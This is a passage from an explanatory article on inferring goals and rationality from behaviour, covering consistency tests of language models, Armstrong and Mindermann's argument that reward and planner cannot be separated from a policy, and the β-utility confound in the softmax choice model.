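The two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, were sensitive to the format of the questions. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 rounds into a single prompt, Qwen's index for risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739, and Llama's index for sharing fell from 0.968 to 0.756. Offering a list of answers instead of a free choice also lowered their scores. The scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed in either case.

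All four models are now old, and their scores are no guide to newer ones. The results of such tests also vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). For instance, Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a person of a certain age or occupation had no significant effect on its consistency, but Andrews cites another study from 2025 in which assigning expert roles made models substantially less consistent.

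When Wang and colleagues had the models play games about sharing and risk, assigning these roles significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7 per cent of the comparisons. A model can therefore be almost perfectly consistent within each role while pursuing different goals in different roles.

Andrews proposes using consistency tests to train language models as well as evaluate them, because the tests don't need correct answers from people. But he emphasises that a perfectly consistent model may have terrible goals. For example, a program that always gives the whole budget to the other person is as consistent as one that always keeps it.

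### Separating goals from rationality

Consistency tests measure how closely behaviour fits some objective, without establishing that the person actually has that objective. Armstrong and Mindermann studied whether any amount of observation could reveal it. They assume that the observer already knows an agent's *policy*, the complete rule for what it does in every situation. They write

policy = p(R)

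Here R is the *reward function*, which represents the agent's goals, and p is the *planner*, which turns any set of goals into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer wants to work out p and R from the policy alone.

Many pairs fit. Suppose a driver usually takes short routes but sometimes misses a turning:

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans | How rational the driver is |
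|---|---|---|
| Short routes | Well, with some mistakes | Fairly |
| Exactly the routes taken | Perfectly | Perfectly |
| Long routes | Badly, with occasional lucky mistakes | Hardly at all |
| Anything except the routes taken | Always picks the worst option | As little as possible |
| Nothing in particular | By habit, whatever the goal | No loss, since all routes tie |

Every row predicts the same driving in every situation, so watching the driver for longer cannot rule any out. Long routes can be the driver's goal if the planner is also reversed, because the two reversals cancel out.

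The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Scientists do this all the time, and a preference for simplicity breaks the tie between search procedures in the no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails here. They measure simplicity by program length, as Legg and Hutter do, and argue as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour determine the policy. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces it. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
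2. A program for the policy needs only a short addition to describe an agent that wants exactly what it does and plans perfectly. The same is true of the agent that wants nothing and acts from habit.
3. These absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.
4. Reversing the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation that the driver wants long routes is about as simple as the sensible one.

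Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must include facts about bias that can't be determined from the policy alone. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation must specify how much of each price was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture by pointing to the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

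The proof requires a programming language in which the additions are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but they would already have to know which explanation is sensible.

This matters for building a machine that helps people get what they want. If we assume nothing about how well people plan, then whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible regret for some possible set of human goals.

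### Careless or indifferent

The same problem appears in a simple formula that researchers often use for people who make mistakes. It assumes that better options are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen:

probability of choosing option a = exp(βu(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(βu(b)) over all options b

Here u is the utility of an option, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. The choice is random when β is 0, and the person almost always chooses the best option when β is large. β can therefore seem to measure rationality.

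But β and u appear only as a product. If we double every utility and halve β, all the probabilities stay the same. Dividing the probability of one option by that of another and taking the logarithm gives

ln(probability of a ÷ probability of b) = β × (u(a) − u(b))

Suppose a driver takes the 100 km route on 73 per cent of trips and the 110 km route on 27 per cent. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so β times the difference in utility is about 1. The driver may strongly prefer the shorter route but choose carelessly, with a difference of 10 and a β of 0.1, or prefer it only slightly and choose carefully, with a difference of 0.1 and a β of 10. A driver who prefers the longer route but usually picks the worse option, with a difference of −1 and a β of −1, would behave the same way. Observing more trips would make the estimate of the product more precise, but would not determine β or the difference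 in utility separately.

Dembo and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in a theory of how people respond to unknown probabilities. In this theory, behaviour depends only on the product of two numbers, one that measures the dislike of such probabilities and one that sets the scale of utility.

Some scores are unaffected by this confusion. If there is also a 200 km route, and the driver takes the three routes on 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent of trips, then β times the utility is about 1 lower for the second route than for the first, and about 3 lower for the third. The second route is therefore one third of the way from the best to the worst, whatever the size of β, so its differential ratio is 0.67 and the driver's average is 0.705 + 0.26 × 0.67 = 0.88. This assumes that the formula is correct and that β is positive. If β is negative, the best and worst routes change places and the average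 is 0.12.

### Assumptions that settle the matter

Fixing the unit of utility is enough to separate β from u. If the driver's utility falls by 1 for every kilometre, the difference in utility between the 100 and 110 km routes is 10 and β is 0.1 per kilometre. This assumption also makes β positive. It may be reasonable for a haulage driver who pays for fuel, but less so for someone on holiday.

Another option is to assume that the person's goals stay the same while their care varies. If the driver takes the 100 km route on 73 per cent of trips when tired and on 88 per cent when rested, the logarithm of the odds rises from 1 to 2, so β must have doubled if the goals are the same. This comparison measures the effect of rest without fixing any unit, but it would be wrong if the driver was also in more of a hurry on the rested days.

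For the more general problem, one can assume something about the planner. Early methods for inferring goals from behaviour assumed that people plan perfectly, and later ones assumed the formula with β. Armstrong and Mindermann report that the formula fits several datasets better, but that it misleads when people repeat the same mistake. For example, a driver who misses the same turning every day will seem to want the detour. Some researchers therefore include specific biases in the planner, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infer the strength of the bias together with the goals.

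An observer can also study the planner in tasks where the goal is known. If drivers are paid to find the shortest route and still miss a certain kind of turning, the observer can allow for that mistake when the same drivers choose their own destinations. This works only if people plan the same way in both situations.

Looking inside the agent may provide evidence that its behaviour does not. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet instead of folding. She may want to win and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to match the bet. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from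 Bob's manner, and whether it stays in when they are good or when they are bad. But one would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view about what counts as rational, which cannot be derived from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another, and they often agree, but not always. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a pair of gambles where many people's choices violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side.
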